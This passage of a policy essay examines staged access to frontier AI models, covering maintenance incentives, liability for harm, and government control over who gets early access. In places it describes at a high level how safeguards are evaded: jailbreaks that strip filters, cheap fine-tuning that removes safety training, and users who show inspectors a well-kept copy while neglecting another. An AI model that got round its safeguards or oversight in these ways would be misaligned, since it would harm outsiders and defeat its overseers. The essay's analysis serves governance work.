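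These influences may be weaker elsewhere. *Land Tenure Differences and Adoption of Agri-Environmental Practices* covers 2,800 smallholders and 4,233 plots in Benin. The farmers used agri-environmental practices more intensively on plots they owned than on plots they rented, borrowed or sharecropped.

The American results matter for AI because they suggest that a user may not need to own an asset to look after it. A tenant who expects to renew for many years also has a reason to take care of the land.

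### Homes that tenants may buy

In rent-to-own housing, the final purchase can be uncertain. *Lease Purchase Development* (Holtzen and Grady, 2015) examines subsidised homes in Ohio that tenants could buy after 15 years as rentals. Of the 1,166 homes that the original owners sold or gave away, tenants bought 60%. Tenants bought 72% of the homes from Cleveland Housing Network, which pioneered the scheme, but only 14% of those from other developers.

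Many of the homes reached the end of the 15 years during a housing slump, which probably reduced sales. Poor management hurt too. Two projects in Toledo did so badly that public bodies took them over, and the county land bank demolished 29 of the homes.

The 60% overstates the chance that a household moving in would eventually buy. Among 760 Cleveland homes sold to people who would live in them, the average home had changed tenants 1.6 times, so about 2.6 households had lived in each, and at most one of them could buy it. Even in these successful cases, a household's average chance of buying was at most about 38%, well below the two thirds in the worked example.

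A tenant in the final year could be much more confident than one who had just moved in. If a scheme for AI models worked the same way, users would have the least reason to invest in upkeep in the early years, when they still had several tests to pass.

Holtzen and Grady did not measure how well tenants maintained the homes, and they found no peer-reviewed study of how well such subsidised schemes work. They warn that buyers on low incomes probably cannot afford proper maintenance or major repairs. A Detroit programme that helped tenants buy their homes did better at keeping them there. Four years later, 85% still owned their homes, according to the University of Michigan's *Detroit housing loss prevention program yields 85% homeownership rate four years later* (2022). The evaluation still recommended an inspection before purchase and financial help with major repairs.

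A contract can make matters worse if it leaves responsibility for maintenance unclear. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Can Lease-Purchase Arrangements Provide Another Pathway to Homeownership?* (2024) lists this among the common pitfalls of lease-purchase housing. A clinic that takes over an AI model could have a contract that doesn't say who repairs the safeguards and no staff who could repair them.

### Upkeep that protects somebody else

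So far, the worked example has covered upkeep that is worth more to the owner than it costs. Now suppose a safety measure costs 10, is worth 2 to the owner and prevents 100 in harm to outsiders. Its total benefit is more than ten times its cost, but an owner who pays for it loses 8.

The owner will pay only if it bears part of the outside harm. If its share is *s*, it gains 2 + 100*s* from the measure, which exceeds 10 when *s* is above 8%. A user that has not yet completed the purchase gains 2*p* + 100*s*, assuming it would be liable for its share of the harm whether or not it became the owner.

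| Chance that the user completes the purchase | Does it pay for ordinary upkeep? | Share of outside harm it must bear before it pays for the safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | More than 10% |
| 50% | No | More than 9% |
| 80% | Yes | More than 8.4% |
| 100% | Yes | More than 8% |

The prospect of owning the model determines whether the user pays for ordinary upkeep, but it has little effect on the safety measure. Making the user liable for slightly more of the harm would affect that measure as much as guaranteeing that the user will own the model.

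Some safeguards also make a model less useful, as Hugging Face found when closed models would not help it respond to an attack. If a safeguard makes the model worth 2 less to the owner, instead of 2 more, the owner will pay for it only if it bears more than 12% of the harm. An owner in that position has a reason to remove the safeguard, much as Hart's contractor has a reason to hire cheaper guards.

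Taxi accidents harm outsiders too, and Schneider's results suggest that owning the cab reduces them. But a driver who avoids a collision also avoids injury and damage to the cab. Some AI maintenance likewise benefits both the owner and outsiders. An electricity network operator that checks whether its model still gives sound repair advice protects its own equipment and its customers. But if it guards the model's weights against theft, most of the benefit may go to other companies that the thief would have attacked.

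### What wears out in a model

A model's weights do not change unless somebody alters them, so the same file, running on the same software, will behave the same way ten years from now. But how well its safeguards suit the world around it will change.

New attacks are the most obvious reason a system can become less safe after it changes hands. People keep finding ways to word a request so that a model complies despite being trained to refuse, and a copy that nobody updates is exposed to each new attack.

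New tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* rates AI systems' autonomy from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 only responds to direct prompts, while one at level 3 works for extended periods with authority to act on the outside world. If a user connects a level 0 model to software that can send emails and run programs, the system may move up the scale without a change to its weights. A safety test that covered only written answers would then be of little use to the user.

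The network operator may also replace its control software, or start seeking emergency advice from a model that it tested on repair plans. It may fine-tune the model, which can accidentally weaken the safeguards. It should repeat the safety tests after each of these changes.

The risk from a model can fall over time. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as developers fix the flaws it can find, and its safeguards matter less once better models are freely available. The amount of maintenance should therefore depend on the results of regular tests, because a fixed schedule could require too little work in one year and too much in another.

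Neglect is also harder to notice in a model than in a machine. Worn brakes make a noise, but a model with outdated safeguards still answers ordinary questions as well as it did before.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The older arrangements rely on four conditions that AI models meet only in part:

| Condition | Car, field or house | Copy of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect damages the asset | It breaks down or loses value | The weights stay intact, but the safeguards fall behind |
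| The user suffers from neglect | Repairs, poor harvests or discomfort | Wrong answers and leaked data hurt the user, while misuse may hurt only outsiders |
| The seller can take the asset back | Usually, though it may need a court order | The provider can end the user's rights, but the user may have kept the file |
| Nobody can copy the asset | True | False, so a user can maintain one copy for inspectors and neglect another |

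The threat of repossession encourages a house buyer to look after the house, but it is a much weaker incentive for a model user who has secretly kept a second copy.

The seller of a house also cares about its condition, because the seller may get the house back. That is why the two parties in the earlier example could share the cost of a repair. A model provider still has the original weights, so it gains little from getting back a well-kept copy. If a user drops out of a deferred purchase, most of the value of the user's upkeep is lost, so the provider has no similar reason to contribute.

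The comparison holds better during the hosted stage, because the provider can still cut off a careless user, who then loses something valuable. It weakens with each step towards ownership, even though the user becomes responsible for more of the maintenance.

### The provider's interest near the handover

A provider will pay for a repair if it expects to benefit for long enough. Suppose a repair costs the provider 10 and saves it 1 for each month it remains responsible for the model. Under the network operator's contract, which transfers lasting rights after 36 months, the provider would stop paying for such repairs after month 26.

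The operator might not take over at that point. If it still had only a 50% chance of passing the final tests, a fix worth 15 to an owner would be worth 7.5 to the operator. During the last ten months, neither party would pay for the fix by itself.

The provider and the operator could share the cost for most of that time. With five months left, the fix is worth 5 to the provider and 7.5 to the operator, which together cover the cost. Sharing stops working about two and a half months before the transfer.

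Holding the most important tests earlier would also help. If the operator passed them in month 24 and its chance of completion rose to 90%, the fix would be worth 13.5 to the operator, which would pay the whole cost. But the provider would have less influence over the operator's behaviour in the final year, because the operator would have less left to prove.

A provider that serves the same model to other customers has another reason to keep repairing it. That reason weakens once most of those customers have moved to a newer model, which could happen well before the transfer. The contract should therefore state which tests the model must pass on the day of the handover, just as toll road contracts state what condition the road must be in.

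### Changes that users do not want

A hosted model has the opposite problem, because the provider may change or retire it while users still want the old version. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT. Many users complained, and within days it restored GPT-4o for paying users. Customers of GPT-5.5-Cyber, by contrast, received advance notice of its retirement.

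A provider can improve safety by retiring models. It can withdraw one whose safeguards no longer work, and with fewer models to maintain, it can test and patch each more thoroughly. But a network operator that has spent months checking a model's advice has to repeat much of that work on the replacement, which may fail in unfamiliar ways.

A provider's changes don't always make a model safer, either. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a working model, and had to reverse the update. A customer who could have stayed on the earlier version would have avoided the problem.

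A hosting contract could let customers keep a fixed version for a stated period and give them time to run the old and new models side by side. It would need an exception for urgent safety problems, and the provider should have to explain why whenever it uses that exception. A user with a lasting copy needs no such contract, but may keep using an unsafe version for years because replacing it is expensive.

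### Support periods and duties on modifiers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, addresses a similar problem in ordinary software and connected devices. Manufacturers must deal with security flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people are likely to stop using the product sooner. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting begins on 11 September 2026, and most of the manufacturers' other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

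A licensed model that comes with the software to run it would probably count as a product under the Act, whereas a purely hosted service mostly falls outside it. A support period would help the network operator, because the provider could not stop issuing security fixes as soon as the transfer approached. But the Act mainly concerns security flaws, and a new way to get a model to give dangerous instructions may not count as one. The manufacturer also cannot make every user install its patches, and five years is a long time to support a model that competitors may overtake within months.

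After the transfer, the user may change the model so much that the provider can no longer vouch for it. Guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. The main test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original model. The modifier's duties then cover only what it changed.

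The threshold spares small developers much paperwork, but it is a poor guide to safety because removing safeguards takes very little computing. MAIAM cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A contract for deferred ownership could instead require the user to repeat the relevant safety checks after any fine-tuning, however small.

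### Bonds, paid patches and renewable licences

A provider could ask the user for a bond that covers neglect as well as leaks, and the user would lose it by failing an inspection. The better inspections are at catching neglect, the smaller the bond can be. In the earlier example, an owner loses 8 by paying for the safety measure. If an inspection has a 25% chance of catching neglect, the bond must exceed 32 to make paying the better choice. If the chance is 50%, the bond only has to exceed 16.

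This remedy is weaker because the system is easy to copy, so the user might show inspectors a different copy from the one its staff use. Inspectors would need access to the live system and its logs. A large bond would also exclude small hospitals and charities, which may be careful but have little spare cash.

Paid patching helps users who want to maintain a model but lack the skill. Most of the cost is in developing and testing a fix, so the total hardly depends on the number of users. Suppose it costs $2 million a year to support an old model. Fifty users would pay $40,000 each. If 40 of them moved to a newer model, the other ten would have to pay $200,000 each. Some of those might leave too, which would raise the bill further for users who cannot easily switch.

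A patch may not work on a modified copy either. If the provider fixes a fault by retraining the model, the new weights lack the user's own changes, so the user must repeat its fine-tuning and tests. Updates to a separate filter are easier to install, but the user can switch the filter off.

Providers could also reduce the maintenance a copy needs, much as more reliable cars made leasing easier. Casper and colleagues discuss removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This seems to work best for whole technical fields, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons, and less well for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. One filtering method used less than 1% of the model's training compute, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's attempt to filter training data for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering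 can help in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Making renewal conditional on tests may be the most promising remedy, because it gives the user a continuing reason to pay for measures that protect other people. Under MAIAM, a system's access depends on whether it has passed tests for dangerous capabilities, whether its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them, whether the records are complete, and whether there have been incidents. A system gets the broadest access its tier permits if it meets these requirements, and the narrowest if it has not yet met them.

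The farmland evidence suggests that renewable rights need not discourage investment if good tenants can expect to stay. The network operator might therefore get a five-year licence with a right to renew whenever it passes published tests, and an outside examiner could settle disputes. This would preserve much of the incentive for upkeep that a final transfer removes. However, the operator would never fully own the model, and if the provider wanted it to stop using its copy, someone might already have made another.

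## Who pays when a staged model causes harm?

A user has little reason to pay for safety measures that protect outsiders unless the user must cover part of the outsiders' losses. Liability law determines that share, and can require the provider, the user, or both to pay after an attack or an accident. The victims bear the remaining losses.

Staged access makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm because some users get the model before others. A bank that had a powerful model months before attackers did has less excuse for leaving a security flaw unrepaired than a bank that had to wait.

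### A bank with a head start

The closest formal model is in Gans (2026), *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, an August working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In it, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. Policy sets how long the bank has exclusive access to the AI model and what share of the damage the bank must pay for. Liability falls on the bank, not on the company that built the AI model.

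A head start gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin, and liability determines how hard the bank works during that time. Landolt and colleagues valued a head start using a game in which the defender acted as if all the damage were its own. A real bank may not do so, because its customers suffer some of the loss.

Gans finds that holding the bank liable for only part of the harm can be best, even when the bank has a head start. An attacker who expects quick repairs has a reason to hurry, which can undo much of what the bank's extra spending achieves.

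The paper's abstract gives no parameter values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a breach would do $100 million of damage, and the bank can spend either $4 million or $10 million on defence. If the attacker keeps a steady pace, the extra $6 million lowers the chance of a breach by ten percentage points. A bank that must pay half the damage saves only $5 million on average, so it keeps its money. A bank that must pay all of it saves $10 million and spends the extra. The attacker then speeds up, with these results:

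| Head start | Bank's share of the damage | Defence spending | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half | $4 million | 30% | $34 million |
| None | All | $10 million | 26% | $36 million |
| Six months | Half | $4 million | 24% | $28 million |
| Six months | All | $10 million | 15% | $25 million |

Without a head start, full liability makes the bank spend $6 million more to prevent $4 million of damage. The chance of a breach would have fallen to 20%, but the attacker hurries. With a six-month head start, the bank does most of the extra repair while the attacker still has no access to the model. Hurrying then helps the attacker little, and the same $6 million prevents $9 million of damage.

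Gans therefore finds that liability should be at least as high for a longer window as for a shorter one. In his main case, where the bank begins with little exposure, full liability is best if the window is long enough.

### Withhold, stage or release

A long window also makes everyone else wait longer for the model. Suppose wide access is worth *V* to the rest of society and a six-month delay forfeits a tenth of it. If withholding the model is worth zero, staged access with full liability is worth 0.9*V* − 25, in millions of dollars, and immediate release with half liability is worth *V* − 34. Withholding is best if *V* is below about $28 million, staged access if it is between $28 million and $90 million, and immediate release above that.

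Gans's model produces the same three outcomes. It also shows that a higher value of wide access can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability. Weaker liability can make sense because, as the window shrinks, heavier liability does more to speed up the attack and less to prevent it.

If AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws, staged access becomes the best choice in more cases, but the window doesn't necessarily get longer. This is probably because the bank can also get more done each week.

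All these results depend on the initial exposure being small. A bank running decades of unexamined code may not fit that description.

### Defenders who had to wait

JPMorganChase, a real counterpart to Gans's bank, got Mythos Preview early through Project Glasswing, but most firms did not. CSIS's *Who Pays?* reports that small and medium-sized firms, which often cannot afford good security, are more likely to be attacked. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Glasswing, adds that firms outside the programme could use only considerably less powerful AI tools.

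Holding every bank fully liable would therefore put many of them in the second row of the table, where full liability does more harm than good. A court or regulator could instead expect more of a bank that had early access, but a cautious bank might then refuse the offer. Applying the higher standard to every bank that was offered access, with enough help to use it, would remove that reason to refuse.

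Liability would do little for overloaded volunteer maintainers, and the threat of a lawsuit might persuade some of them to abandon their projects.

### Should the provider pay without fault?

Gans's model does not specify what the provider owes. In the United States, this is mostly determined by tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation. Under negligence, the provider pays only if its failure to take reasonable care caused the injury, while strict liability requires it to pay even if it was careful.

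Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a 2024 essay in the magazine *Noema*. He compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities so dangerous that the law makes people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. He thinks the questions courts ask in negligence cases are too narrow. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Similarly, a provider that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability if someone got around its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

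Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* extends the argument to models that can break into computer systems.

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School prefers negligence to strict liability. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), he objects that strict liability makes a provider pay for all the harm its model does, although other people receive much of the benefit. In an invented example, a release would bring society $100 million in benefits and $50 million in expected harm, and the provider would earn $30 million. Society would gain, but a strictly liable provider would expect to lose $20 million and would not release the model. Under negligence, a careful provider would release it because it would not owe damages for the harm.

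Weil expects strict liability to slow innovation only where the expected harm approaches the benefits. That is true if providers and their customers capture nearly all the benefits, which seems unlikely for a general-purpose technology. Weil has proposed subsidies to compensate for the benefits that go to others, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how a provider treats a particular request. A provider that must pay whenever someone misuses an answer about medicine doses or computer code will make the model refuse more often, even with a subsidy. Security researchers who already complain about refusals would probably get more of them.

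If the expected harm were instead $120 million, society would lose from the release, and negligence law would prevent it only if a court would call the decision to release careless in itself. Weil doubts that courts will do this. Ramakrishnan thinks they can, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case, *Lance v. Wyeth*, which held that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. The precedent is weaker for a model that helps many people and endangers others, because few such models are too harmful for anyone to use.

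Plaintiffs are already challenging release decisions in court. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch before a Google product. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour.

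He would also make negligence easier to prove when a model does something closely resembling a serious crime. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

A compromise would reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan finds the boundary hard to draw in cybersecurity. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but the case is less clear for one that finds flaws in complex code. The category may also shrink as such models become common, since American courts are reluctant to call a common activity abnormally dangerous, though legislatures could still do so.

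### Harm that no company could pay for

Neither rule works well if the damage would bankrupt the provider. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures, assuming that the developer can lose no more than its assets:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost plus expected loss under strict liability | Expected harm to society |
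|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a reason to do more, because extra care improves its chance of escaping liability. His figures support this only in part. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would pay $50 million for it and save $10 million over the basic one. But it would not pay $200 million for the comprehensive programme to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million.

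Weil's remedy is punitive damages for near misses. If an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add damages for the larger risk. This works only if near misses are common. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could cover the whole risk by adding $10 billion to the damages each time. With only ten, they would have to add $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Courts would also need to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and Weil acknowledges that the methods for doing so still need work.

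### Logs as evidence

The form of release affects what victims can prove. A hosted model's logs may show that an attacker used it, but after an attack with open weights, victims may be unable to show which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that a provider can therefore reduce its exposure to liability by choosing the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a court might counter this incentive by finding the choice careless, but strict liability provides no such check.

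The same difficulty can arise with a hosted model if the customer has zero data retention, which also removes records that an injured outsider might need.

Liability can also discourage safety testing, because a test that reveals a danger may later help a victim prove that the provider knew about it. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits cannot replace regulation before release, in which government bodies or neutral experts check that developers investigate the risks properly.

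### Developers who expect no harm

Even a developer with enough money to pay for the harm it causes may take too much risk if it is overconfident. Suppose society expects a model to do $80 million of harm, while its developer expects $20 million of harm and a profit of $50 million before paying for it. Even if the developer must pay for whatever harm occurs, it still expects to make $30 million, so it releases the model.

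Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that charges based on harm generally fail in this situation, because a regulator cannot observe how optimistic each developer is. They propose that the regulator either permit release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the trial's results to decide whether to allow wider release. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society, provided the regulator acts on society's view of the risks.

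Guerreiro and colleagues describe Project Glasswing as this kind of trial. However, Anthropic itself decided what should follow, and the participants were selected defenders, whose use of the model may reveal little about how criminals would use it. Such a trial would also have to use hosted access, because the provider must be able to reverse the release.

### What a contract can shift

Providers and users can divide losses between themselves in advance. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that developers of ordinary software usually offer it "as is" and disclaim all liability in the terms that customers must accept. Makers of physical goods once used similar disclaimers, until courts rejected them.

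A disclaimer binds only the people who agreed to it. If a security firm uses a vetted tier to test a client's network and damages a hospital's system by mistake, the hospital has signed nothing and can still sue both the firm and the provider.

The contract may then determine which of them ultimately pays. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, including claims by outsiders. Suppose the firm has indemnified the provider, a court awards the hospital $20 million, and the law lets the hospital collect the whole sum from either of them. If the firm has only $8 million in assets and insurance, the provider must pay the other $12 million despite the indemnity. A provider that relies on an indemnity should check that the user is insured. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, which may make such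 insurance harder to get.

The rules of an access tier also help establish who was at fault. For example, a member of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier who attacked a stranger's server would break the rule against testing systems without permission. OpenAI could close the account, but that would not compensate the server's owner.

Prompt reporting can limit the damage, but users may fear that their reports will be used as evidence against them. A contract could reduce that fear by lowering a user's indemnity for incidents it reports within a fixed time and raising it for incidents it conceals.

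### Where the loss would probably fall

Courts have only begun to decide cases about general-purpose AI models. Under ordinary negligence, the division would probably look like this:

| Form of access | When the provider might pay | When the user might pay | Why victims might get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Careless safeguards or monitoring | Misuse or careless reliance on answers | The attacker is unknown or has no money |
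| Vetted tier | Careless vetting, or ignored signs of abuse | Work beyond what the approval allows | The approved user is too small to pay |
| Licensed copy | Faults present when the user received it | Careless fine-tuning, security or monitoring | Neither side's records show whose fault it was |
| Open weights | An unreasonable decision to publish | Misuse or careless changes | Nobody can identify the attacker or the model |

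The provider bears the most responsibility for harm under hosted access because it can see and stop misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues for a healthy mix of open and closed models, acknowledges that firms providing access are often best placed to detect abuse.

Publishing weights does not remove a provider's liability. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* traces the belief that it does to a discredited theory that charities need not pay for the harm they cause. A licence that forbids misuse adds little protection for victims because, as Tech Policy Press' *How to Regulate Unsecured Open-Source AI* observes, criminals and hostile states ignore such terms. Weil adds that if one company's open release pushes a rival to launch a dangerous model too soon, the rival's victims probably have no realistic claim against the first company.

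The developer and the user share responsibility most evenly when the user has a licensed copy of the model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that receives a model's weights and fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. If the university does this carelessly and a patient is misdiagnosed, he would hold the university liable, and the developer only if it had reason to expect such carelessness. A developer that tested the university's security and skill just before sharing the weights would have a good defence if the university passed, but a poor one if the university failed and the developer shared them anyway.

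Making the user liable helps only if it leads the user to watch the system more closely. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, reaches this result for false answers, and the same reasoning seems to apply to misuse. An electricity network operator that holds its own copy of the model can monitor every request, so it should bear most of the loss from its staff's mistakes. It cannot detect a fault that the provider knew about and concealed, so the contract should leave the loss from such a fault with the provider, even after the operator gains lasting rights.

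## Who chooses who gets access?

Whoever chooses the early users decides which defenders get a head start. AI companies made this choice themselves until the summer of 2026, when the US government barred some users and then began helping to choose others.

### Companies, governments and outside examiners

The company that built a model usually knows it best, because it has the test results and can see how customers use the model. It can close accounts that look suspicious. It can also add users quickly, as Anthropic did when it expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks. A customer it wrongly rejects may be able to buy a similar model from a competitor.

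However, the company also earns money from the customers it admits. Amazon was one of Glasswing's launch partners, and the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* describes it as Anthropic's primary cloud computing backer. But Amazon also had a good claim to a place because many other businesses run on its servers, so favouritism is hard to prove or rule out.

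A government may know about threats that no company can see, such as which power companies a foreign state is trying to break into. It can compare models from rival developers, and it doesn't profit from a launch. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share unreleased models with it. But CAISI has far fewer staff and far less computing power than the big companies, according to Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). A government can also reward its friends, and a company it treats unfairly can't turn to a competing government.

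An independent examiner would have no model to sell and less reason to please a president. It could apply the same rules to every developer. The most detailed plan for such a system has not been implemented.

### Three tiers and the highest-tier rule

Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation USA, want regulators and standards bodies, rather than developers, to administer access. Their *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers, named after their purposes. Tier 1 is for learning by students, teachers and the general public. Tier 2 is for research, development and business use. Tier 3 covers frontier systems, whose weights nobody could download. Outside auditors would get access to the upper two tiers.

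An examiner would place each AI system in a tier by scoring it on four axes:

| Axis | What the examiner looks at | What points to Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Training compute, general benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities | Mainly the results of the dangerous-ability tests |
| Autonomy | How long and how freely the system acts without a person | Extended work with authority over outside actions |
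| Domain | Where people use the system | Fields such as power grids, defence, aviation or biological design |
| Usage and safety | The developer's stated purpose and its evidence of safety | Live use in those fields, or autonomous operation |

The system then goes into the highest tier that any axis indicates:

*T* = max{*T*(capability), *T*(autonomy), *T*(domain), *T*(usage and safety)}

A small model that reads sensor data and switches equipment in a power network might be only Tier 1 by capability, but it belongs in Tier 3 because of its domain. A developer cannot get a frontier model into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching aid, because a stated purpose can raise a model's tier but never lower it.

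The rule makes it harder to miss a danger, but it causes many false alarms. Suppose a system belongs in Tier 2 on all four axes, and the examiner has a 10% chance of scoring it too high on each axis, independently of the others. The chance that at least one mistake puts it in Tier 3 is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Averaging the four scores would produce fewer false alarms, but three low scores could offset a high one and cause the examiner to miss a serious danger.

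Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign the tiers. Developers can do it themselves, which is fast, but nobody checks their work. Legislators can set thresholds, as the EU has done for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but laws are slow and such thresholds are crude. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies that certify each system against published tests. National AI safety institutes would certify systems in their own countries, and an international standards body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the internet's technical protocols.

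Nobody has tried the scheme. Toh and Jain acknowledge that it depends on a young science of evaluation, that some developers will publish their weights regardless, and that limits on frontier access concentrate capability in fewer hands. The scheme is also less precise about users than about models. For Tier 3, they would judge applicants by legitimate need, responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. Two banks could easily meet these criteria when there is room for only one.

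### The order of 2 June

During the spring, the US government moved towards having a say in who gets access. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that in early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting all new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. According to Tech Policy Press, others had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

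President Trump cancelled a signing of the order in late May because he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and worried about competition with China. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary process:

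1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the partners' head start, and the order sets no limit on how long that head start can last. The public could therefore wait much longer for release than the 30 days that news reports often described.

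The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. But Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), warns that participation may become nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so an organisation left off the partner list could not use it to sue for a place.

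### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive barring all foreign nationals from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive relied on export controls, which can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this was the first known use of these controls by the United States on a particular frontier model.

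The directive left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other AI companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

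The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that technology ends up with the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

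Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter telling the company that a licence was "no longer required". The government had therefore required a licence for two models less than a fortnight after issuing an order that disclaimed any licence requirement. The two actions are legally compatible because the disclaimer covers only its own section of the order and leaves export law alone. But together they made the word "voluntary" less reassuring to developers.

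### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and two related models on the same day that Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5. The company had already shown the models to the government, and at the government's request it offered them first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI did not name the partners, but the Los Angeles Times put their number at roughly 20.

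Accounts differ on who chose the partners. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Los Angeles Times reported that the administration had approved them. The partners were chosen before any agreed process existed, because the order had given officials until 1 August to write one.

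OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with Lutnick two days earlier. The company complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It presented the preview as the quickest route to a wider release within weeks, and a public version followed. OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. It accepted that Sol might pose unforeseen dangers when combined with other tools, although it judged the model to be below its internal risk threshold and better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking.

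### Why the administration stepped in

The administration's worry came from Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and alarmed everyone by describing a cyber weapon. But Sacks thought there was "some truth to it", and the flaws that Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find in Firefox support that view.

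Officials had a more specific reason for concern about Fable 5. Only filters separate it from Mythos 5, so anyone who found a reliable way around them, called a jailbreak, would have something close to Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not seem possible today. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

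If officials waited for proof of harm, they might act too late. Suspending a hosted model is also far easier to undo than a successful attack on a power grid.

The government could also help organisations that companies have less reason to seek out. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities are poor customers for an expensive model. The June order tells agencies to help them obtain AI security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

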